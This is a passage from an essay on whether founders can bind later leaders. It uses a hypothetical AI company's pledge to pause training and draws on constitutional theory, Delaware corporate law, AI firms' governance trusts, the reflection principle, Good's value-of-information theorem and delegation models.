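Northlight's chief executive could face the same pressure as Kis's party leaders. An executive who privately thinks the virus test is sound might still set it aside for fear that investors would otherwise appoint someone more reckless. That wouldn't be irrational, but the founders could have foreseen it and had a good reason to give the decision to someone investors can't dismiss.

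### How far the reply succeeds

Kis shows that rational people can have reasons to bind themselves even if they do not think badly of their successors. The case for judicial review is weaker than the case for parliaments. Kis has found one source of error that judges escape, but they may be prone to others, since they are few, usually come from similar backgrounds, and never have to seek votes in poor districts. Kis admits that only evidence from many countries over long periods could show whether courts protect rights better.

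People also disagree about procedures, as Waldron stresses. Kis answers that they can judge a procedure without first agreeing about its results, by asking who has the time, information and right incentives. This works well in simple cases. Two people with opposite views on abortion can agree that a judge shouldn't hear her own brother's case. It works less well if they have to decide whether nine judges or 500 legislators understand abortion better, and each of them knows how the judges are likely to vote. Eisgruber's complaint in *Democracy and Disagreement* that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are helps Kis here. Comparing a court with a parliament may be too crude if the two correct each other over many years, though that also makes it even harder to be sure which arrangement is best.

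Even if Kis is right, his argument gives the founders very little authority. If citizens should keep a procedure because it is more likely to produce the right decisions, they have that reason no matter who chose it, and they would lose it if they discovered that another procedure worked better. The wishes of the people of 1950 hardly matter, except that changing the rules too often does harm of its own. Jefferson could have accepted most of this without giving the dead any rights.

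### Elster's second thoughts

By 2000 Elster had changed his mind about constitutions. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

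Constitution-makers often want to restrain particular people. Holmes mentions the clause in the American Constitution that limits the states' power to interfere with contracts. Creditors and their allies put it there to resist debtors who wanted relief, not to guard against being tempted to forgive debts themselves.

Elster also came to think that he had taken the comparison between a person and a society too far. Part of a person can plan for her whole life and restrain her other impulses, but no group of citizens has a built-in claim to speak for everyone. "Society has neither an ego nor an id", he writes. Waldron makes a similar objection.

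Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind anyone. A person can hand her car keys to a friend, but a society has almost nobody outside it who can enforce its commitments. International lenders may make it expensive for a country to break them, but can't make it impossible. Rothwell calls Elster's two doubts the binding-others problem and the non-bindingness problem. Madison warned in 1788 against relying on "parchment barriers", and *Parchment and Politics*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that stood in the way.

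Self-binding does sometimes happen in politics. Holmes gives the example of governments that commit themselves to repaying their loans. They do it partly to resist the temptation of tax cuts and printed money, but also "in a bid to become a Siren", because lenders charge less to a borrower they trust. This strategic commitment restricts the people who make it. Elster (2009), in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, finds some truth both in the view that legislatures writing constitutions bind themselves and in the view that they bind others to gain more freedom, but considers each too simple.

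### Binding procedures and binding outcomes

A founding group can try to settle what its successors will decide or only how they will decide it. Suppose Northlight's founders consider two drafts of their promise. The first, which they published, has a fixed test and safeguard. Under the second, an outside panel will hear the evidence and decide whether training may continue, and the company will accept its decision. When the new chief executive brings the data against the virus test, the first draft still requires a pause, whereas the panel under the second can consider the data and may agree with the chief executive.

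The second draft is easier to justify to people who never signed it. The founders only have to claim that leaders under commercial pressure shouldn't judge their own case, not that the founders understood the models of 2028 better than the people who built them. The new chief executive could accept that claim while thinking the founders quite wrong about viruses. The first draft is defensible only if the founders were right about the test and the security, and were so sure of it that no later evidence should count.

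The line between setting a procedure and fixing an outcome is not always sharp. The villagers chose their field when they chose their voting rule. Northlight's founders could stop stronger models for good by requiring all twelve directors to agree before training resumed, knowing that one of them never would. That rule would be a procedure only on paper. A fair test is whether new evidence could realistically change the result, and whether someone with the opposite view of the risk could accept the rule.

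Founders can sometimes justify fixing an outcome too, especially when it protects their successors' ability to decide. A parliament that abolishes elections takes a choice away from every later parliament, so a ban on abolishing them leaves later generations with more power. Northlight's founders could use a similar argument to forbid their successors from dismissing the panel in the middle of a case. Such an argument is harder to make for fixing a particular virus test.

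The founders' claim is weakest if the new leaders have studied the evidence carefully and honestly disagree. If the new leaders had merely panicked at a rival's launch, the directors could hold them to the promise for a few weeks and expect them to be grateful afterward. But if they still think the test is wrong a year later, the founders cannot dismiss their view as a temporary lapse in judgment, and the founders' own opinion is older and based on less data.

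## What the law says about binding successors in office

Whether the founders' promise still binds Northlight depends partly on where they made it. The same wording has very different legal force in a press release, a board resolution, a contract and a company charter. Judges have often dealt with officeholders who try to bind their successors, and they start from the position that the successor is free to decide.

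### One legislature and the next

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that an act of Parliament limiting the power of later parliaments is not binding. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, quote the American version of this rule, that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", and add that the Supreme Court clearly treats it as an axiom.

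Suppose a legislature introduces a carbon tax in 2026 and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it before 2046. Under the traditional rule, the tax is valid and stays in force until a legislature repeals it, but the two-thirds requirement does not bind later legislatures. The legislature of 2030 can therefore repeal the tax by a bare majority.

One reason is that both legislatures got their power by winning an election, so the later one has no less authority. If the clause held, people who voted in 2030 would have less say than people who voted in 2026. Such clauses would also appeal most to a majority that expects to lose the next election. A constitution normally needs very broad agreement before it can bind anyone, but 51 per cent of legislators could pass this clause, and removing it would take 67 per cent.

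Posner and Vermeule think courts should drop the rule. They find no good basis for it in the Constitution, and they point out that legislatures often restrict their successors in ways everyone accepts. A government that borrows money for thirty years, or appoints a 45-year-old judge for life, constrains later governments in ways they cannot simply vote away. Entrenchment could also be useful. A company may refuse to build a factory if it expects the government to raise taxes once it is built, and a tax rate that later legislators could not easily change would reassure the company.

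Levinson and Sachs (2015) give this argument some support. They distinguish formal entrenchment, such as the two-thirds clause, from functional entrenchment, which gets a similar result by other means. For example, a party can redraw electoral districts in its own favour, restrict who may vote, admit new states it expects to win, or hand decisions to judges and agencies. They find only an "uneasy case" for policing formal entrenchment while leaving functional entrenchment alone.

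In a reply to Posner and Vermeule, Sterk (2003) objects that they never settle whether courts should enforce entrenched laws, which is a serious gap. If the legislature of 2030 repealed the carbon tax by a bare majority, a judge enforcing the entrenchment would have to rule that the repeal had failed, and so side with a legislature that voters had since replaced. Sterk also worries about unfairness between generations, and about interest groups that capture one legislature and keep the benefits long after losing their influence.

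Posner and Vermeule are right that a debt can restrict a later government more than a two-thirds clause does. But a debt changes the situation later legislators face and lets them decide how to respond, whereas the clause takes away the decision without changing the situation. If the legislators of 2030 learn that the carbon tax isn't reducing emissions, a debt from 2026 does not stop them from acting on that, but the clause might prevent them from changing the tax.

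The Supreme Court case that Posner and Vermeule discuss, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), shows how a government can make a promise that later decision-makers can break only by paying, as with the fine in the economists' example. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress largely abolished that treatment in 1989. The court accepted that Congress could change the law, but held the government liable to the banks for breach of contract.

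### The directors who tied the next board's hands

Company boards raise the same problem, and the most detailed American case law on it comes from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Under Delaware's statute, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Changing the charter, which is the company's founding document, normally takes both a board proposal and a shareholder vote.

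In August 1998 Mentor Graphics made a hostile bid for Quickturn Design Systems, whose directors thought the price too low. Mentor offered to buy the shares directly from shareholders and also campaigned to replace the board with its own nominees, who could let the sale go through.

Quickturn already had a poison pill, a standard defence against hostile bids. If a bidder buys more than a set percentage of the company, the pill lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a bidder buys 20. If every other shareholder then buys one new share for each old one, there are 180 shares, and the bidder's stake falls from a fifth to a ninth. Bidders therefore stay below the limit until the board cancels the pill, which a newly elected board can usually do on its first day.

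Quickturn's directors changed their poison pill to prevent that. For six months after taking office, a newly elected board could not cancel the pill if doing so would help a bidder who had backed the new directors' election. The old directors said new directors would need time to learn what the company was worth. This reverses the usual difficulty with Ulysses contracts, because the earlier decision-makers claimed to be better informed. But the provision did not fit that explanation well, since it allowed a new board that knew just as little to sell the company to another buyer immediately.

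In *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (Holland, 1998), the Delaware Supreme Court struck down the provision on grounds that did not depend on the directors' motives. The court reasoned that the statute gives each board full power to manage the company, and that any limit on that power has to be in the charter. Quickturn's charter contained none. For six months, the provision would have kept new directors from fully carrying out their duties on a question of fundamental importance to shareholders, whether to sell the company.

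If Northlight is a Delaware company and its founders simply passed a board resolution in 2026 forbidding later boards to resume training, the resolution would probably fail for the same reason. Whether to train the next model is about as fundamental a decision as an AI company makes.

### A founder's right to say no

Quickturn's directors restricted a later board by themselves, whereas the restriction in the Moelis case was part of a contract with someone who could enforce it. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his approval in advance for most important decisions, such as issuing shares or changing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023.

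In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for company disputes, ruled that the approval rights were invalid. The directors were supposed to manage the bank, but the agreement let them do so only as far as the founder allowed. The court accepted that a company may sign ordinary commercial contracts that limit what it does, such as loans with conditions, but objected that this agreement rearranged who governed the company. The bank could have given the founder much the same powers through its charter, but it hadn't.

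Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature acted within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the company statute has allowed a company to promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. The company must get something in return, and the contract may not contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter. Directors still owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty when they decide whether to sign such a contract and whether to honour it. A court could therefore still rule against a board that signed one just to keep itself in office.

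The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision against the bank on 20 January 2026, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. Waiting too long to sue bars a challenge to a voidable provision but not to a void one (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). The approval rights were at most voidable because the company could have achieved the same thing lawfully. The court took three years from 2014 as its guide to how long the fund had to sue, and the fund waited about nine (HSF Kramer, 2026).

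The court therefore never decided whether the original agreement was valid, and according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), it avoided ruling on the substance of the new statute. *Quickturn* is still good law, but founders can now get around it more easily. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the ruling on delay to make such agreements harder for shareholders to challenge in practice.

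### Where Northlight could have put its promise

The founders' safest choice would have been to write into the charter that the company may not train a stronger model until an outside panel is satisfied with its security. The directors of 2028 would have to obey this provision and could remove it only with the shareholders' consent, for which the charter could require more than a simple majority. That gives the shareholders the final say, which is awkward if the founders were worried about commercial pressure, because shareholders lose the most money from a pause.

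A contract gives the final decision to someone else. Under the 2024 statute, Northlight could probably sell one share to a charity that works on preventing epidemics and promise not to train stronger models without its approval. The charity could look at the new data on the virus test and release the company from the promise if the chief executive was right. But if the company broke the contract, a court might struggle to value the charity's loss in money, so the charity would need to ask for an order to stop the training.

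A public benefit purpose restricts successors much less. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director could cite that purpose to support a pause, or to oppose one if she believed that a less careful rival would take the lead.

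The public, including people who might die in an epidemic, cannot enforce the balance either, because Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it. The purpose is more useful to directors who already want to pause, because it helps protect them from investors who would sue over the lost profits. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room".

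Under both *Quickturn* and the rule for legislatures, courts treat officeholders' use of their own judgement more as a duty than as a privilege. Officeholders owe that judgement to voters or shareholders and must base it on current facts. Their predecessors can't excuse them from this duty, because it was never owed to the predecessors. But Delaware lets a company's owners limit the duty through the charter, and since 2024 it has also let boards limit it by contract. The law therefore protects successors fairly well against earlier holders of the same office, but much less well against owners and contract partners.

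Northlight's new leaders may be legally free to drop the promise and still owe something to people who relied on it, so the law doesn't settle whether they ought to keep it.

### Choosing the successors instead

Founders who can't dictate what a later board decides may still be able to influence who sits on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an attempt to do this, has up to five trustees who are meant to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which pays nothing and carries no vote on general shareholder business but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

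That power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. They now fill four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic confirms in its filing that they generally have authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

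Anthropic's seven co-founders kept a good deal of power through a company they own. It holds one Class F share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.

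The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report that a special rule applies to one of the Trust's four directors. If the trustees choose that director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The Trust can therefore count on three seats and the founders on three, and in a dispute the employees may decide who gets the seventh. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the company's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, presumably has this arrangement in mind when he concludes that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

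The trustees also choose their own successors, so the founders' influence over the board weakens with each round of appointments. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, but loops presumes it allows some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the US central bank and a physicist. They may choose sensible directors, but nobody could predict from the trustees' careers what those directors would think of a particular virus test.

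This is a weakness if the founders want a particular result, but otherwise it is the arrangement's main attraction. Apart from its role in approving risk reports, the Trust works mostly by appointing directors, and those it appoints in 2028 can use everything people have learnt by then. The arrangement also directly addresses the founders' fear about motives, because trustees with no shares gain nothing when the company ships a product early.

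OpenAI's version gives the appointing body more formal power. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the business. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time. Directors are unlikely to dismiss themselves for giving in to commercial pressure, so the Foundation's power will be more effective if the two boards have fewer members in common.

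OpenAI's experience also shows how hard such powers can be to use. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, while most of the directors who removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to choose the company's leader, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. Anthropic's employees, who may decide the seventh seat, will often also own shares.

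If Northlight had such a trust, its directors would still have to decide what to do about the chief executive's data. They would have no order from the founders to pause, and no shares giving them a financial reason to hope the data was right. Though chosen for their independence, they might know much less about viruses than the chief executive does.

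## When a later, better-informed opinion deserves deference

Northlight's directors may have to rely on a chief executive who understands viruses better than they do. The founders had a similar problem in 2026, when they wrote rules for people who would know more than they did. Philosophers have studied a simpler version, in which someone expects to be better informed later and wonders how that should affect her opinions now.

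In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer called the reflection principle. Suppose you somehow found out that tomorrow you will think rain on Saturday 70 per cent likely. Under the principle, you should think it 70 per cent likely today. In symbols:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

Here A is any claim, P is your probability now, P′ is your probability at some later time, and the vertical bar means "given that". Your probability today should be the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each.

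The principle is easiest to accept in an example from van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). At six in the evening, a weather forecaster announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. But under his own procedures, his forecast at eight the next morning will be below 20 per cent whatever data arrive overnight. Something must be wrong with the evening forecast, because he already has enough information to lower it.

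Van Fraassen had earlier defended the principle by showing that people who break it will accept trades that are certain to leave them worse off. In his example, a boy thinks one block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he trades three marbles for one block, and next year he trades nine blocks to get the marbles back. Both trades seem fair to him when he makes them, but he ends up with eight fewer blocks. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments, because they assume a theory of decision that may be too simple.

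If the principle had no exceptions and applied to successors too, Northlight's founders could hardly justify binding anyone, because a founder who expected the leaders of 2028 to believe a model was safe would have to believe that now.

### Why Ulysses is a problem for the principle

Before he reaches the island, Ulysses believes that steering towards the Sirens would be a disaster, but he expects to believe, once he hears them, that it would bring peace and happiness. Under the reflection principle, he should adopt that later belief now and not have himself tied to the mast. Most people think he is sensible to be tied up, so his case looks like a counterexample to the principle.

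Van Fraassen replies that the principle covers only genuine opinions. A dead man has none, and someone who repeats what a hypnotist planted in his mind is not expressing his own. If the song takes away Ulysses' ability to form opinions, what he shouts from the mast is no guide to what he should think beforehand.

Van Fraassen has a different reply for someone who will still be in control of his thinking. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist is not a materialist, but his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks he should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons and treat any new sympathy for materialism with suspicion, rather than simply predict his conversion. Similarly, people who predict rain from the pain in their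 chilblains start to wait for a stronger pain when the chilblains get worse.

These replies leave out many ordinary cases. Van Fraassen mentions fear, tiredness, alcohol and infatuation, and imagines a diner who has drunk a bottle or two of wine and some brandy and is confident that he can drive home. The diner's confidence seems to be a real opinion, and a bad one. A chief executive under pressure from investors is more like the diner than like someone under hypnosis.

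The advice to the scientist is also hard to apply to successors. A founder can resolve to look after her own reasoning, but she can't do this for someone the company hasn't hired yet.

### When the later opinion is worth having

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, collects further counterexamples. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not start to believe that she can fly. William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that you have spaghetti one evening in ten. You will then think it 10 per cent likely that you had spaghetti tonight, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

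A company can also lose knowledge over time. If the people who ran Northlight's tests in 2026 left and nobody kept their notes, the leaders of 2028 might know less than the founders did about why the promise took the form it did.

Briggs keeps the principle but adds two conditions. You should adopt your expected later opinion if you are certain that the evidence you get will be true, and that you will respond to it as you now think someone with that evidence should. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) likewise treats van Fraassen's principle as one about learning and other improvements in a person's opinions. The cases of the drug and the forgotten dinner don't meet Briggs's conditions, but the case of the woman whose dentist rang about the X-rays does, provided the clinic really did mix them up.

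Hardly anyone can be certain of meeting both conditions, so Briggs also gives a formula for people who expect to fall short:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect the later opinion to be too high. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin has landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain it was heads if he tells you so. Even if he is only guessing, he has an even chance of being right, so the correct probability is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 95 per cent. Your certainty would be too high by 0.05, which is D. You should therefore discount your later opinion a little, but it would be a mistake to ignore it.

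This suggests that the founders could partly defer to their successors. If they expected the leaders of 2028 to call a model 95 per cent safe when the evidence supported only 85, they could subtract ten points from that estimate. Commercial pressure mostly pushes in one direction, so the founders can't expect the leaders' errors to cancel out. If the leaders overrated evidence about as often as they underrated it, their estimates would need no correction on average.

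They may also find it hard to say what counts as an error. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She is 90 per cent sure that a few years there would make her believe in God. Her future belief is a reason to believe now if the course would teach her to notice evidence she currently misses, but not if it would only lower her standards. It might do some of both. Years inside an AI company could affect a new chief executive in the same way. One who arrives frightened of the models and gradually stops worrying may have learned how they work, or may have got used to the risk because everyone else there has.

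### What a free test is worth

The founders also have to decide whether to settle the matter now or wait until somebody knows more. A theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 seems to support waiting. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account. Good's forerunners include Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper.

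I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will use it well. A decision's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The information may mislead her on a particular occasion, but on average she does at least as well by looking at it before deciding.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Northlight's next model is dangerous. Proceeding yields +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and pausing yields 0. Without a test, proceeding has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the company should pause.

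Suppose Northlight has a free test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. Out of 100 such models, 80 would be safe, and the test would clear 72 of them and wrongly flag 8. It would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly clear 2. The table shows how much each result contributes to the expected value.

| | Test clears the model | Test raises the alarm | Total |
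|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +5.2 | −17.2 | −12 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the company has to choose one row, and the better total is 0. With it, the company can choose the better entry in each column, proceeding if the model is cleared and pausing if the alarm sounds, which is worth 5.2 altogether. Choosing column by column can never be worse than choosing one row, because anyone who wants to can pick the same row every time. Good's proof makes the same point for any number of acts and results. If f(j, k) is what act j contributes when the result is k, then:

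Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The example also fits the reflection principle. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 18 in 26, or about 69 per cent. After an all-clear, it is 2 in 74, or about 3 per cent. Averaging the two, weighted by how often each result occurs, gives the original 20 per cent.

A poor test can be worth nothing. If it were right only 70 per cent of the time, proceeding after an all-clear would be worth −0.4, so sensible leaders would pause whatever the result, and the test would make no difference to them. Leaders who followed it anyway would do worse than if they had no test.

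### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's conclusion is false without some further assumptions, as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* also argues. Gathering the information must not use up money, time or opportunities, and it must not change the facts that matter to the decision. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow accept these conditions but think the theorem can fail even when they hold.

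Suppose a clock has a blank face and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, you can tell its position only to within one place on either side. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or for one that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54. Even then seems twice as likely as odd, so you bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you would do better not to look. You can't correct for this, because you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open.

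This problem might arise if nobody could say clearly what a test had shown, which is close to what Anthropic reported about models near a threshold. A test that is merely unreliable does not cause it. Northlight's test is wrong one time in ten, but everyone can tell whether the alarm has sounded.

Good also assumed that people care only about expected value. Many people would choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides the outcome in each case. In each choice, both options pay the same on 89 of the tickets. If people learned beforehand that the ticket drawn was one of the other 11, both choices would be between the same two options, and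 in one of them they would have to abandon the option they now prefer. In that case they have a reason not to find out. Ahmed and Salow claim only that such preferences aren't obviously irrational.

### Successors who ignore the alarm

The most important assumption for Northlight is that whoever sees the test result will use it well. Suppose the founders leave the decision to the leaders of 2028, who always proceed after an all-clear but ignore an alarm with probability q. Their discretion is worth 5.2 − 17.2q, or about 3.5 if they ignore one alarm in ten. Once q exceeds about 0.30, its value is negative, and the founders would do better to forbid the stronger model, even though a good test exists. If the test were right only 80 per cent of the time, that threshold would be about 0.17.

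Successors can be somewhat biased and still be worth trusting. With these figures, proceeding is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Leaders who put it at 50 per cent after an alarm, when they should put it at 69, would still pause. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) treats deferring to someone as preferring to decide by her opinions rather than one's own, which does not require agreeing with them exactly. In the LessWrong post *local trust*, Alice is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something, but she would still make a better decision than the person considering whether to delegate to her.

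Leaders may also judge the danger correctly and proceed because they care less about the harm. If the harm would fall mostly on other people, and they counted it as 4 instead of 100, proceeding after an alarm would look slightly better to them than pausing. The reflection principle may give the founders good reason to defer to their successors about how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't give them reason to defer about how much a stranger's death matters.

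### A rule tied to the test

The founders can write a rule that the company must pause if the alarm sounds and may proceed if it does not, rather than trusting their successors completely or forbidding the model. If the company follows the rule, the founders get the full 5.2, however tempted the later leaders are.

Ahmed and Salow defend a general principle behind such rules, which they call Conditionality. If you can freely make your action depend on the true answer to a question, you should, even if you will never learn the answer. They imagine a gambler who can't tell what a coin is made of but has a computer that can. She can program it to bet one way if the coin is one metal and the other way if it isn't. Northlight's founders are in a similar position, since they may have left long before anyone runs the test.

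The rule has to give exactly one instruction for every possible case. Ahmed and Salow describe someone who decides to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive. He won't know what to do about a Toyota Land Cruiser, which is both, or a Citroën 2CV, which is neither. A pause rule could fail in the same way if the founders covered only a clear pass and a clear fail, and the testers then reported that they couldn't tell which it was.

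Somebody also has to report the test result honestly. If leaders who would have ignored the alarm can get their staff to report an all-clear, the rule is worth 5.2 − 17.2q, the same as leaving them free to decide. So the rule adds little unless someone outside their control runs the test or checks it.

Even a rule that works perfectly stops the leaders from using anything they learn beyond the test result. Suppose they could identify every false alarm. There are 8 in 100 cases, and proceeding in those cases would add 0.8, for a total of 6. But if they also ignored all alarms with probability q, their discretion would be worth 6 − 18q, which is less than the rule's 5.2 once q exceeds about 4 per cent. So the rule can be better even when the leaders know much more than the test can show. This result depends heavily on the harm being ten times the benefit. If the harm and benefit were closer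 in size, the extra knowledge would count for more, and the founders might prefer to leave some discretion within limits.

Northlight's chief executive claims to have shown that the test is badly designed, not that this alarm was false. If the directors agree that the alarm means nothing, the chance of danger falls from 69 per cent to the 20 per cent they started with. That is still well above 9 per cent, so they should still pause. To justify going ahead, the chief executive also needs evidence that the model is safe. The same data might provide it, for instance by showing that models like this one hardly ever help anybody make a virus. The directors should then revise the 20 per cent too, but a rule that mentions only the old test would stop them from acting on that evidence.

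### What a pause leaves open

A pause is also easier to reverse than a decision to proceed. If Northlight pauses by mistake, it can start training again next year, but if it trains a stronger model without adequate security and criminals copy the weights, it can't retrieve the copies. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, the value of being able to choose later with more information.

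Suppose the chance of danger is only 5 per cent, but the test will not be ready for a year. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting for the test and obeying it has an expected value of 8.05, because the test would catch nine out of ten dangerous models. As long as the delay reduces that value by less than 3.55, the company should wait, even though it would be right to proceed if it had to make a final decision today.

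Founders have a better claim to make their successors wait than to make them go ahead. If the wait proves unnecessary, the successors lose some time but can then use everything they know. If the founders have instead promised investors to release every new model on schedule, and one of those models turns out to be dangerous, better-informed successors might discover the mistake too late to correct it.

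But a pause keeps options open only if it can end, and it improves decisions only if people learn something during it. If the company must build the stronger model to learn how dangerous it is, a pause also stops that learning. Yet building the model is not a free observation in Good's sense, since thieves could steal the weights during the experiment.

The usual reply is that a company may never recover a lead it loses to a rival, which would make pausing irreversible too. In the 5 per cent example, even if losing the lead would leave Northlight with nothing, waiting would still be better unless the chance of losing it was above about 44 per cent. A company with a close competitor might well face a chance that high, so the reply has some force when the danger is small.

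The risk of losing the lead is a much weaker reason to proceed after an alarm. In the original example, proceeding then is worth about −66 on average, so losing the lead would have to be worse than that to justify it. Losing a market wouldn't be nearly bad enough. Losing the lead might be bad enough if a reckless rival was likely to cause a similar catastrophe, as METR feared when it proposed its escape clause, but only if Northlight could prevent that by staying ahead. If the rival would release its model anyway, proceeding would expose the public to two dangerous models instead of one. A chief executive who wants to proceed for this reason should therefore have to explain how Northlight's lead would stop the rival.

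## Weighing better information against worse motives

Northlight's founders can set limits and let their successors decide within them, which is a middle option between complete freedom and a single instruction. Parents do the same when they let a teenager come home any time before midnight. Economists call this delegation. In their model, a principal sets the limits, and an agent who knows more but wants something a little different chooses within them. The principal can neither see what the agent sees nor pay the agent to behave better.

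### A cap on risk-taking

Suppose the right level of risk for Northlight in 2028 lies between 0 (training nothing new) and 1 (training as fast as possible), and the founders consider every level equally likely. The leaders of 2028 will know the right level, but commercial pressure will make them want to exceed it by a fixed amount, b. The founders measure the loss as the square of the error, so missing the right level by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing it by 0.1.

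Leaders with full discretion always overshoot by b, which produces a loss of b². If the founders fix the level in advance, their best choice is one half. This prevents the leaders' bias from affecting the outcome but also makes no use of their knowledge, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full discretion is better than the fixed level if b is below about 0.29 and worse if it is above.

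A cap can do better than both. Leaders who want less than the cap take what they want, and leaders who want more have to settle for the cap. With a cap of c, leaders reach it whenever the right level is at least c − b. In those cases the right level lies between c − b and 1, and averages (1 + c − b)/2. The founders should set the cap equal to that average, because the average is their best guess at the right level when the cap applies. Solving c = (1 + c − b)/2 gives c = 1 − b.

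When the right level is below 1 − 2b, the leaders still overshoot by b, which adds (1 − 2b) × b² to the average loss. In the other cases, a share of 2b, the company takes 1 − b, and the right level is anywhere from b below that to b above it. The squared error in these cases averages b²/3, which adds 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, for any b up to 0.5. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the same formula and credits it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work and to later economists.

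| Bias (b) | Loss with full discretion | Loss with level fixed at one half | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 | 0.6 | 0.0747 |

With a bias of 0.1, the cap constrains the leaders only one time in five and does slightly better than full discretion, while a fixed level would produce about eight times the loss of full discretion. With a bias of 0.4, the leaders get the level they want only if the right level is below 0.2, and the cap is only a little better than the fixed level. With a bias of 0.5, no useful discretion remains, because the cap is one half and the leaders would want at least that much even if the right level were 0, so they always choose exactly one half.

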